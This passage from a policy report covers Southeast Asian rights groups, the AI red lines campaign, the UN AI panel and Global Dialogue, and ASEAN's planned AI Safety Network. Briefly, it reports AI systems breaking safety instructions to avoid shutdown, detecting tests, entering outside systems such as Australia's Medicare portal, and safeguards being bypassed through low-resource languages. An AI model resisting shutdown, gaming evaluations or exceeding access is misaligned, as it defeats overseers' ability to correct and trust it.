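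Its section on AI takes the same position. Manushya objects to the mass extraction of personal data, to the treatment of content moderators in the Philippines, Kenya and India, and to public subsidies for data centres when many people can't afford food. It tells readers to dismiss companies' human rights reports as public relations. It also rejects voluntary frameworks, including the Global Network Initiative, which brought civil society leaders to New Delhi. It wants international tax changes that would move power and resources away from corporate monopolies.

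The submission came out about six months after the call was launched and mentions neither the campaign nor loss of control. Manushya evidently didn't adopt the frontier agenda as its main account of what is wrong with AI. It might have said more about loss of control in another setting, since the UN had asked about protecting human rights defenders and a discussion of self-replicating software would have been out of place.

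### How much they agree on

Manushya and the campaign agree in substance on binding rules, since both positions would take away developers' freedom to set their own limits. Manushya wants the UN to stop deferring to corporate self-regulation, and the campaign wants a treaty. Its call asks governments to build on companies' voluntary commitments, which Manushya would presumably dislike, but it also asks them to enforce those commitments against every provider.

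Safety advocates and Manushya agree less on what "human control" is for. Safety advocates worry that nobody will be able to direct a powerful system, while Manushya's cases involve officials or executives who have too much control over systems and data. Both accepted the same sentence by signing, but they may expect it to lead to different laws.

Signing doesn't commit anyone to the whole programme. The computer scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he signed although he couldn't fully endorse the word "soon" in the text. According to the website, its answers, including the ten examples, may not reflect every signatory's views. Manushya has therefore endorsed the demand for international prohibitions, but not necessarily a prohibition on self-replication.

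A civil society reading of the call can combine both sets of concerns. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview published by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, discusses bans on mass surveillance and on AI that people can't deactivate as parts of one programme. The interview is with Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, a group that helps civil society use AI. He does not say which bans should come first if governments accept only some of them.

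There are already signs that the surveillance prohibition could get less priority than other red lines. The organisers held six workshops in five countries, including one in Singapore, with government representatives, company researchers and civil society leaders. They report that the same six subjects came up every time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber abilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass surveillance may have come up in some workshops, but it is not among the six. The call itself mentions mass unemployment, but none of the ten suggested red lines concerns jobs, the most widespread worry in FMA's workshops.

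### Governments as authors and enforcers

Governments that spy on their critics would help write and enforce the red lines. The organisers expect each state to turn the treaty into domestic law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and punish violations. A Thai regulator with those powers could protect people from a dangerous model, but it could also refuse to license one that answered questions about the monarchy.

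Manushya's submission provides the best regional evidence for this objection, although it doesn't apply it to red lines. Manushya argues that the UN Convention against Cybercrime gave governments "a stamp of approval" for more surveillance, and cites plans in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines to verify social media users' identities, which would make anonymous criticism riskier. But its sources for Indonesia and Malaysia concern protecting children online, so the convention may not have caused the plans in those two countries. There is still a real danger that a state will use an international agreement as cover for surveillance.

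Advocates of red lines can answer that narrow prohibitions are harder to abuse. The laws Manushya describes rely on flexible terms such as "fake news" and "public order", whereas a ban on self-replicating AI would give police little excuse to arrest someone for a Facebook post. This argument works for most of the behaviours and for nuclear weapons, but it is weaker for impersonation and manipulation. Indonesian police have already arrested a student over an AI image of two presidents kissing, and a broadly written rule against deceptive AI could give them another charge to use.

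The organisers also propose an impartial international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance. Its inspectors could test whether a model helps people make weapons. They would need a different kind of access to find out whether police were using an ordinary model to search for activists, and the governments most likely to use models this way would be the least willing to grant that access.

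Another possibility is to start without those governments. The campaign cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers and civil society achieved even though the largest military powers stayed out. A smaller coalition could write a stronger ban on surveillance, but people in a country that didn't join would gain little from it directly. They might still benefit if member countries stopped their companies from exporting surveillance systems.

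The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival states want to avoid disasters that cross borders, and they call red lines the "lowest common denominator" among states. That is a good reason to expect some agreement on loss of control, but also a reason to expect little on surveillance, which many governments find useful. Manushya could end up having supported a treaty that restrains developers in California but not police surveillance in Bangkok. Such a treaty might be worth having if loss of control is a serious danger, but it would not meet most of the demands in Manushya's submission.

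### Before the deadline

By late November 2026 governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. The organisers had hoped states would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, but the summit's declaration did not mention safety. They had also suggested that a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers could open treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

Support for the general idea grew in September. Leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, though France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of control. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports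 that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there against any drift "toward global governance". The United States and China did reach a deal on AI incidents, but it is narrow and far from a list of prohibitions.

France gathered its own coalition in November, when six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that no Southeast Asian country signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either. CeSIA, which helps run the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration was too weak.

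The prohibition with the longest history, a ban on autonomous weapons, did no better. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 21 November, states at a conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Governments agreed instead to continue the talks for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). By then, more than seven years had passed since the Bangkok groups launched their campaign for a ban.

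On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if states meet that timetable, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

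## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue of 2026

When Guterres asked states for a multilateral framework in November, the UN already had two new bodies working on AI. The General Assembly had created both by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and other groups discuss how to respond. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Shortly before, the panel published a report, and two civil society coalitions from the Global South issued a joint statement. Loss of control is a prominent subject in the panel's report but does not appear in the joint statement.

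### The panel's members and mandate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, had both signed the call for AI red lines, but the panel makes no policy recommendations. At a United Nations briefing on the panel's report, an AFP journalist compared the panel with the UN's climate scientists and asked whether it should at least be able to warn that some path could end humanity. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He added that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the panel.

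Only one other member comes from Southeast Asia, the Singaporean economist Leslie Teo. Indonesia, the region's most populous country, has no member.

The General Assembly limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so neither can take up autonomous weapons, which groups in the region have campaigned against since 2019. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres still called for controls on such weapons when he opened the Dialogue.

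### Loss of control and human rights in one report

The panel warns that the gap between fast-improving AI and weak methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", though it does not mention extinction. It expects the risk of losing control to grow as people give AI agents more freedom to act. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Some can also detect when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how they will behave afterwards. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further.

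The panel concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It does not estimate how likely a loss of control is, and most of the misbehaviour it describes happened in laboratories. The public learned only after the report came out that AI agents had entered Australia's Medicare portal and other outside systems.

The panel devotes two sections to human rights. It describes surveillance that lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and opaque systems whose decisions people can't effectively challenge. It also cites an estimate that images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries had been turned into sexual deepfakes. These concerns resemble the complaints that EngageMedia and FMA had collected in Indonesia and the Philippines.

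Beyond individual fakes, the panel is concerned that people may gradually lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood, which it calls "epistemic erosion". Politicians may benefit from what is known as the "liar's dividend" by dismissing genuine recordings as deepfakes. AI can also produce enough messages to create a false appearance of public agreement. In the research the panel cites, extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and their false claims were as persuasive as their true ones.

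Few countries have the computing power to shape the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has 10%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The panel warns that this concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability.

Concentration also creates a problem for both rights groups and frontier safety advocates, because companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely choose which results governments see. The tests may also miss dangers in much of Southeast Asia, because models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Khmer or Lao.

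### Ressa's warning

Ressa went further than the report she was presenting. "The risks — to societies, to security, and to our species — are too high," she said in a United Nations (2026) press release. She said at the briefing that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists had to agree on it and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. Her statement about risks to the species is therefore better evidence of her own view than of the panel's consensus.

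She did not explain how AI might endanger humanity. Her three main points at the briefing were that progress was not slowing, power was concentrating and control was not guaranteed, and she left most of the technical explanation to Bengio. She spoke in more detail about disinformation, which she said kept her up at night. In the Philippines she had watched lies destroy a reputation in days that had been built over decades, and make "the illegal look legal". She expects generative AI to do the same faster, more cheaply and tailored to each person.

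Ressa described a social danger in 2023 when she compared the release of AI to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project. By 2026 she was presenting a threat to humanity as part of the same problem. Her 2026 warning is the most prominent of its kind from a Southeast Asian journalist, but she gave it as co-chair of a UN panel, and no Philippine rights group had asked her to speak on its behalf.

### Why the coalitions reject the "emerging AI order"

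The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance wrote the joint statement, and CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy group in the Alliance, published the full text. The coalitions argue that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because a handful of American and Chinese corporations take most of the wealth and power while communities in the South bear much of the burden. Those communities supply minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour for training models, but have little say in how companies use them.

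The coalitions write that these companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. The panel's figures for the United States and China also add up to 90%, but they measure where the largest clusters are, not who owns them. An American company's data centre in Malaysia would count towards the coalitions' figure but not towards the panel's American share.

The coalitions want the UN to support a "South-led AI paradigm" based on human rights, development and environmental limits. They make five main demands:

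- **An end to "AI extractivism".** Developers would follow the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full proof is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm.
- **Common but differentiated responsibilities.** Under this principle, familiar from climate agreements, all countries share a problem but richer ones do more about it. Here it would mean global commitments to pay for locally led AI in the South.
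- **Corporate accountability.** Governments would halt sales and use of AI that seriously endangers people's rights, including spyware, autonomous weapons, social scoring and remote biometric recognition. They would also adopt a proposed UN treaty that would hold transnational corporations liable for abuses.
- **Fairer rules on data.** Countries could govern data flows according to their own development needs, and communities would have rights over data about them.
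- **Public computing power.** A "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries fund together, would give researchers in developing countries access to a shared network.

In its submission *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asked for differentiated responsibilities to become a "ground norm" of AI governance, citing the long-term damage that extraction in the digital economy had done to the Global South.

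The coalitions apply the joint statement's precautionary principle to human rights violations, damage to democracy and the environment, and discrimination in public services. The statement does not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control or frontier models as a category. Someone who fears loss of control could still use the principle to argue against training a more powerful model before anyone knows how to control it.

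Public computing power is a more difficult issue because a shared facility would reduce the South's dependence on a few companies but could also increase the number of institutions able to build dangerous models. The panel points to a similar trade-off with models that anyone can download. Developers in poorer countries can adapt them to local needs, but nobody can recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. The coalitions don't discuss how they would manage these trade-offs, perhaps because their main worry is that the South has too little capacity.

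### Few members from Southeast Asia

Lean (2026) reported the joint statement to Southeast Asian readers in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, written from Penang for Third World Network. Lean describes the coalitions as networks of developing-country groups. Third World Network was on the Forum's member list in 2023, so the report was a member's account of its own coalition's position.

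That list, in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, has 15 organisations, including Oxfam International and two Dutch research groups. Third World Network is the only one with a clear base in Southeast Asia. The Just Net Coalition, another Forum member, has an indirect link to the region, as its page *JNC Members* includes someone from ISIS International in the Philippines. The Forum also held a strategy meeting in Penang in March 2024, which Third World Network helped organise, according to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum*. IT for Change, an Indian organisation, runs the Forum's secretariat.

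The Global South Alliance had no Southeast Asian organisation among its first 13 members. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Global South Alliance welcomes 13 new members* shows that the alliance doubled in size in 2025 and admitted one Indonesian group, the Center of AI and Tech Innovation for Democracy (PIKAT). Another new member, Tech Global Institute, works in Southeast Asia and several other regions.

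The published statement names no individual signatories. EngageMedia, FMA, Manushya, FORUM-ASIA and CIJ are not on either coalition's membership list, though the Forum's list may have changed since 2023. The statement is therefore weak evidence of opinion in Southeast Asia, although it is good evidence of what the two international coalitions want. Some people in the region had already disagreed with the coalitions on at least one point. The coalitions want "development sovereignty" over data, but some of the experts Jun-E Tan interviewed for EngageMedia considered talk of sovereignty a distraction from weak privacy laws at home.

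### The meeting in Geneva

More than 3,000 people took part in the Dialogue, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. All 193 UN member states could attend, and Tanner and colleagues write that all of them sat at the same table, which conflicts with the UN's count.

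The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Those groups did not necessarily use "safety" to mean the frontier AI agenda.

On 31 July five civil society coalitions, including the two behind the joint statement, published their assessment in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called the meeting an important start and praised its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. But they reported that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, that discussion of human rights was uneven, and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. The complaint about Indigenous Peoples is similar to Sangma's account of technology meetings where the few Indigenous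 people present felt patronized.

Some of the coalitions' requests reflected practical problems. They asked the UN to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list, make any panel changes at least two weeks ahead, and give people who couldn't attend or speak a way to contribute. They also wanted help with visas, especially for people from the Global South, and more online and regional consultations.

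### From the joint statement to the read-out

The five coalitions asked the Dialogue's co-chairs to call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. Their examples include one common concern in frontier AI safety, AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. This example did not appear in the joint statement three weeks earlier. The coalitions do not say who proposed it, and it may have come from one of the three that had not signed that statement.

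| Subject | Panel's report | Joint statement | Civil society read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Discussed in detail | Not mentioned | Not named, but asks for human oversight of AI agents |
| Chemical and biological threats | Growing concern, extent uncertain | Not mentioned | Prohibition or moratorium |
| Mass surveillance | Described as a threat to privacy | Moratorium on remote biometric recognition | Prohibition or moratorium |
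| Autonomous weapons | Outside the mandate | Moratorium | Prohibition or moratorium |
| Concentrated computing power | Measured, with possible responses | Global public facility | Support for local models and data |

The coalitions also want safety defined more broadly. They describe sexual deepfakes and disinformation aimed at women as "safety failures in their own right", and ask for assessments of AI systems' effects on women before deployment. Citing the panel's warning about a shared reality, they propose a working group on authentic content and information integrity, with a central role for civil society. They want precaution to be the starting point for developing and deploying AI.

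Like the joint statement, the read-out is not a Southeast Asian document. One of the five coalitions, MAP-AI, is an initiative of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and an Indian law centre (GNI, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). That March, Manushya had told the UN that it rejected GNI as a voluntary framework.

The co-chairs later published their own summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and its wider effects, unequal capacity between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Rights groups can cite the third area in campaigns at home. The list contains no prohibition and no mention of loss of control.

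### How the UN format compares with the summits

The UN format addresses part of the complaint about invitation-only summits, because every government has a right to attend. Geneva drew 163 delegations, compared with 28 countries at Bletchley and about 118 in New Delhi. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later Brookings discussion without naming the speakers. Some participants thought the UN format gave Global South governments their first genuine opportunity to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract.

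However, a government's participation does not ensure that its critics can take part. An activist from Manila or Jakarta still needs travel money, a visa and a place on the speakers' list. More than 1,000 organisations took part, but that total includes companies and universities and does not show how many rights groups came from Southeast Asia.

Civil society groups also disagree about whether companies should have a role in policymaking. In 2023 the Global Digital Justice Forum rejected the "equal footing" model, in which companies take part alongside governments, because it gave large technology firms an "illegitimate seat at the policy table". The Global Digital Rights Coalition, another of the five groups behind the read-out, asked for a "truly multistakeholder approach" in its submission, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). A more inclusive Dialogue would satisfy the coalition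 but could leave the Forum's objection unanswered if it also gave companies more influence. The International Telecommunication Union's new AI commission, which first met in Geneva on 8 July, includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Anthropic alongside heads of state and government.

The Dialogue's main weakness is that it cannot bind anyone. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* sets out its mandate, which is to discuss cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions. It cannot adopt the coalitions' moratorium or make a company submit its model for testing. The panel can give governments reasons to take these steps, but it has chosen not to recommend them. Governments can ignore the panel's evidence, just as they can ignore a summit pledge.

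The Dialogue may not last long enough to develop stronger powers. The panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session. That session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Most activists from Southeast Asia will need an American visa to attend.

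## AI safety bodies inside Southeast Asia

ASEAN has chosen Kuala Lumpur as the base for its own AI safety body, and most of these activists could get to a meeting there more easily than to one in New York. Singapore already has a government institute that tests AI models, and the nonprofit AI Safety Asia brings together officials and experts from across the region. AI safety is therefore no longer only a foreign agenda, but the regional version is mostly about adopting AI without fraud, bias or accidents. Rights groups have made many requests to ASEAN and its governments about AI in general, but have said little about the new safety bodies.

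### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced the plan for an ASEAN AI Safety Network in January 2025, at a meeting of the region's digital ministers in Bangkok. Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year and made the network one of its economic priorities. A centre that the Malaysian government runs with the World Economic Forum carried out a feasibility study and consulted the member states, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). ASEAN's leaders adopted the founding declaration at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025. They open the declaration by reaffirming their interest in unlocking AI's potential while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

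The ASEAN AI Safety Network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines, and support national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. It will assist two existing bodies, a regular meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance. Governments acknowledged risks including misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm, and the gap in technical capacity between member states. CADE's summary does not mention loss of control or frontier models.

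One argument for a network was that it would let member states pool staff and research, since most could not staff a safety institute of their own. *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025), an article by the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, points out that many of them lack the expertise to audit a company's algorithms or reduce bias. Governments unfamiliar with AI might not recognise the harm it does.

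The network is voluntary and non-binding, so it cannot require anything of governments or companies. This was a choice, since ASEAN sometimes writes binding rules on technology. Its Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which covers online trade, data flows and cooperation on AI, is legally binding, according to *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN* (Kao, 2026). Member states have thus been readier to bind themselves on digital trade than on AI safety.

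In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Kao also said there was a shared consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". That would fit the frontier agenda and comes close to the demand in the superintelligence statement, but he did not explain how ASEAN would stop AI from doing so, and none of the network's listed functions would. He also overstated the consensus, since companies abroad are trying to build systems that surpass humans.

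### From declaration to secretariat

The network has been slow to start. Two days after the leaders adopted the declaration, Gobind promised a regional headquarters in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). Malaysia still had to present a formal proposal to the other governments for how the network would operate. In January 2026, the digital ministers endorsed the declaration and Gobind said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

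Officials then began referring to the network as if it existed. The digital ministers' Hanoi declaration named it as one of the mechanisms for joint safety work, according to VietNamNet's *ASEAN digital ministers meeting adopts Hanoi Declaration on digital cooperation*. ASEAN and Japanese ministers agreed to cooperate through it, in a text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. But in July Kao still said it "will be formally established within this year". No launch appears to have been reported by early December.

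The Philippines became ASEAN chair in 2026 with different priorities. In its May summit statement, ASEAN (2026) welcomed a Philippine plan for a hub to help small businesses use AI, and a shared computing facility open to researchers from every member state. It also looked forward to a September AI summit that would gather the private sector's views. The statement's paragraphs on the digital economy mention neither the safety network nor human rights. One chair's priorities can easily lose attention under the next, which may partly explain the delay.

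### Civil society's role in the network

The declaration formally includes civil society in the network. CADE, an international project that supports civil society in digital policy, finds three references to it. Governments recognise that AI safety needs coordination that includes civil society and communities, list civil society among the network's partners, and encourage it to take part in discussions. CADE concludes that civil society is an "integral component" of the design.

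That conclusion is too generous, because none of the passages CADE quotes gives rights groups a seat, a budget or the right to comment on drafts. Officials have since often left them out when describing the network. The Malaysian government's statement on the adoption lists the expected partners as other governments, international organisations, industry leaders and academia. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN’s Next Leap in AI Governance* describes a network that connects "policymakers, researchers and industry players". Kao spoke of governments, academia and industry.

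These lists all include industry and leave out civil society, the imbalance that rights groups complained about at the global summits. However, the lists come from press releases and may only be shorthand. ISIS Malaysia recommended starting with definitions, guidelines and risk assessment, and consolidating a network of different stakeholders only in the last of three phases. If ASEAN works in that order, rights groups could be brought in only after officials have decided what counts as a safety problem.

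### Singapore's AI Safety Institute

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is the region's nearest equivalent to the bodies that Britain and the United States set up after the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 it joined its American and British counterparts in the first international pilot for jointly testing foundation models, according to Ee and Kraprayoon's *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement* (2025). ISIS Malaysia describes the institute's approach as business-friendly, with an emphasis on innovation and practical use.

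Brookings notes that Singapore developed Project Moonshot, its toolkit for evaluating generative AI, with large technology firms. A rights group that doesn't want companies to evaluate their own systems could object to this. However, Singapore has released another testing tool, AI Verify, as open-source software, so outsiders can examine and use it.

Singapore's government is probably closer to the frontier AI safety agenda than any other in the region. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that countries needed common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). The organisers of the red lines campaign also want an international body, but one that would enforce prohibitions.

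### AI Safety Asia and its roundtables

AI Safety Asia, founded in 2024, is the region's best-connected AI safety nonprofit. Smaller ones include Safe AI Philippines and AI Safety Vietnam, which signed the red lines call. Between September 2024 and March 2025, AI Safety Asia held six online or in-person roundtables that covered all eleven Southeast Asian countries and drew more than 1,000 participants. Their theme was "AI Safety: X Risks or Spectrum of Risks?", where "X risks" are existential risks and the "spectrum" includes problems such as disinformation and job losses. The report that Brookings published with AI Safety Asia in August 2025 grew out of these discussions.

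None of the 25 speakers listed in the report represented a human rights or digital rights organisation, although the text gives the number of panellists as 29 in one place and over 30 in another. Those listed include officials from Singapore, the Philippines, Brunei and Cambodia, a former Indonesian trade minister, academics, technology lawyers, a journalist and several AI safety researchers. Brookings says the roundtables drew on civil society, which is true in a broad sense, since one speaker came from a youth organisation and others from nonprofits that work on AI safety. EngageMedia, FMA, Manushya, FORUM-ASIA and CIJ are also missing from the longer list of contributors.

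The organisers chose panellists for their expertise in AI policy, involvement in their country's digital sector and ability to represent a group such as government or civil society. EngageMedia, which published a report on AI governance in the region in 2021, would have qualified. It may have declined an invitation, and rights advocates may have been in the audience, but the panellists who discussed how to weigh existential risk against more immediate problems included no one from the organisations that document those problems.

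### A "blind spot" for catastrophic risk

The Brookings report defines catastrophic risks as improbable but very damaging, such as human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation, possibly after a loss of control. It contrasts them with "societal" risks such as unemployment and disinformation. Its conclusion calls frontier AI and catastrophic risk a "major blind spot across the board" in Southeast Asia.

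They attribute this mainly to governments' priorities. Officials have limited time for AI policy and see AI's economic benefits as more certain than the findings of a young safety science, so they tend to treat AI as part of the digital economy. Priorities also vary by country: outsourcing jobs in the Philippines, data protection and cybersecurity in Vietnam, and immediate problems such as misinformation and cybercrime in Myanmar and Timor-Leste.

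"Blind spot" implies that governments should be paying attention, as one would expect from an organisation founded to promote AI safety. The observation is still plausible and fits the rights groups' own records, which have no category for loss of control. But it is now somewhat dated. In 2026 Singapore's cybersecurity agency and the Philippine central bank both warned about attacks using frontier models, so at least some officials now take those models seriously as a security threat.

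The report recommends more regional cooperation on catastrophic risk, but it defines AI safety more broadly, to include fairness, transparency and accountability, and acknowledges that the term is not neutral. A rights group could accept most of this definition but would be less likely to accept the report's praise for the region's close work with big technology companies, which it contrasts with the European Union's greater distance. The report does call for safeguards against conflicts of interest, and it lists inclusive engagement among the region's remaining gaps.

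### Does exclusion increase the danger?

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that leaving Southeast Asia out of international discussions makes it more vulnerable to frontier AI. Kraprayoon also spoke at one of the AI Safety Asia roundtables. They say that when a few countries design the tests and safeguards, those countries plan for their own criminals, languages and defences. A test of how much AI helps hackers may therefore be a poor guide to the threat from the gangs that run scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, or to the risk in countries with weaker cybersecurity than the United States. Tools for defence may be too expensive, or may not work in local languages. Countries left out of technical work also miss a chance to train people who could fix these problems.

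Ee and Kraprayoon add that other countries would suffer too. Anyone in the world who can translate a request into Thai can exploit a model's weaker safeguards in that language. Scam centres in Southeast Asia took an estimated $3.5 billion from Americans in 2023. In one early demonstration, AI agents completed a scam from start to finish 36% of the time, and agents have become far more capable since.

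The argument about testing is convincing because it explains how exclusion would lead to harm. The argument about attending summits is weaker. Indonesia and the Philippines were at Bletchley while Thailand and Vietnam were not, and there is no obvious sign that the first two are better protected as a result. Useful inclusion probably means technical work like Singapore's, together with access to models before release.

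Ee and Kraprayoon's list of threats covers organised criminals, terrorists and foreign states, particularly China. It leaves out Southeast Asian governments that use AI against their own citizens, which EngageMedia and Manushya see as one of the main dangers. The two rights groups do share Ee and Kraprayoon's concern about scam centres, where many of the workers are victims of trafficking. Better safeguards against automated fraud would help the people it targets but would not free workers held in the compounds.

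Ee and Kraprayoon also want ordinary people to have more say. They write that technology "is something that happens to" these people, and that existing public processes can't be relied on to take in their views. They suggest using online platforms to map where large numbers of people agree, as a pilot involving the Taiwanese project vTaiwan has done. Rights groups also ask for public participation, but usually through consultation with organisations that represent affected people.

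### Jun-E Tan's work in both fields

Jun-E Tan, who wrote EngageMedia's early research on AI and human rights, has since worked on regional AI safety. She spoke at the January 2025 roundtable on Malaysia and Thailand and co-wrote an article for the Khazanah Research Institute that argues for regional cooperation. The article warns that governments are sidelining AI safety in a race for technological supremacy, and it supports the ASEAN network as a way to give the region a single voice (KRI, 2025).

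The article mainly argues that AI harm crosses borders. Scam farms in Myanmar and Cambodia have adopted AI quickly, and traffickers have forced more than 200,000 people to work in them. Online scams cost the world an estimated $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. Malaysia can't protect its citizens from such harm by regulating only at home. Tan and her co-author want countries to train staff together, monitor incidents and share data. They add that a bloc of 700 million people would have more bargaining power with technology companies than any one member.

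Some of this continues her earlier work. In 2019 she complained that the region had little say in AI principles, and a shared incident monitor would do for all of ASEAN roughly what EngageMedia does for Indonesia. But the 2025 article does not mention human rights or state surveillance, which she had called an imminent threat in 2020, and it treats governments mainly as partners. She may still see surveillance as a threat, since accusing ASEAN governments of spying would be awkward in an article urging Malaysia to lead within ASEAN.

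Tan also did not move from human rights to extinction risk. The article lists unsafe AI and malicious use among its concerns but does not discuss loss of control. Her career shows that one person can work in both human rights and AI safety with much the same knowledge, and that the regional meaning of "AI safety" is broad enough for her to do so without adopting the frontier agenda.

### The Kuala Lumpur dialogue

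Rights groups could discuss these plans with officials at the August 2025 dialogue in Kuala Lumpur. A manager from Malaysia's National AI Office said the office was working on a national roadmap and a regulatory framework. It emphasised innovation and adoption, with projects in medicine and farming. A member of Indonesia's AI task force presented a draft white paper and ethics guideline, and said AI should be a means rather than an end. He also wanted ASEAN to support cooperation between countries.

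The civil society recommendations were mostly about power over data and decisions. Participants asked for a risk assessment covering threats to decent work and "data colonization", meaning foreign companies' extraction of local data. They wanted the government to create a way to take cases to court, with clear liability for AI-generated content, and to set accuracy standards through consumer protection law. They also said a working group should include different ethnic groups and communities, because datasets might otherwise reproduce society's ethnic and religious prejudices.

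Rochmah's account of the meeting mentions neither frontier models nor the ASEAN AI Safety Network. The second omission is more surprising, because Malaysia was preparing the network at the time, a Malaysian AI official attended the meeting, and her article came out a month after ASEAN's leaders had adopted the declaration. The participants may have discussed the network without making it a main topic, or they may have thought national law would matter more.

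### "Rights at the Core"

On 4 February 2026 Access Now, EngageMedia, FORUM-ASIA, Oxfam and the Wikimedia Foundation launched "Rights at the Core", a briefing paper on ASEAN's digital policies. Two of the five are Asian organisations and the other three work worldwide, but they had consulted civil society groups across the region, including at the assembly in Kuala Lumpur. They launched the paper in Manila because the Philippines had just taken over as chair of ASEAN.

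The main recommendation on AI in Oxfam's *ASEAN in the Digital Age* (2026) is that ASEAN's human rights commission develop a regional framework for AI, based on human rights and environmental sustainability, in consultation with civil society. The report also calls for guidelines on a right to opt out of AI-powered services, and for the ASEAN Secretariat to put people's welfare ahead of corporate interests. It says member states should consult civil society, including women, young people, migrants, people with disabilities and Indigenous Peoples, at every stage.

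The choice of the human rights commission matters because its job is to protect rights, whereas the safety network belongs to the digital ministers, whose main business is the digital economy. The commission is weak, however, because governments appoint its members and it decides by consensus. A framework written there would have a better starting point but no more force than one from the network.

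The launch announcement mentions neither the network nor frontier models, although ASEAN's leaders had approved a body with "AI safety" in its name three months earlier. This is weak evidence about the groups' interest in either, because an announcement has room for only a few points, but it does show which points they wanted journalists and officials to hear first.

Judging by its listed functions, the network could help with some of the demands from Kuala Lumpur and Manila, but not with those that need legal force:

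| Demand | Made in | What the network could do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use and human oversight | Kuala Lumpur | Recommend both in regional guidance |
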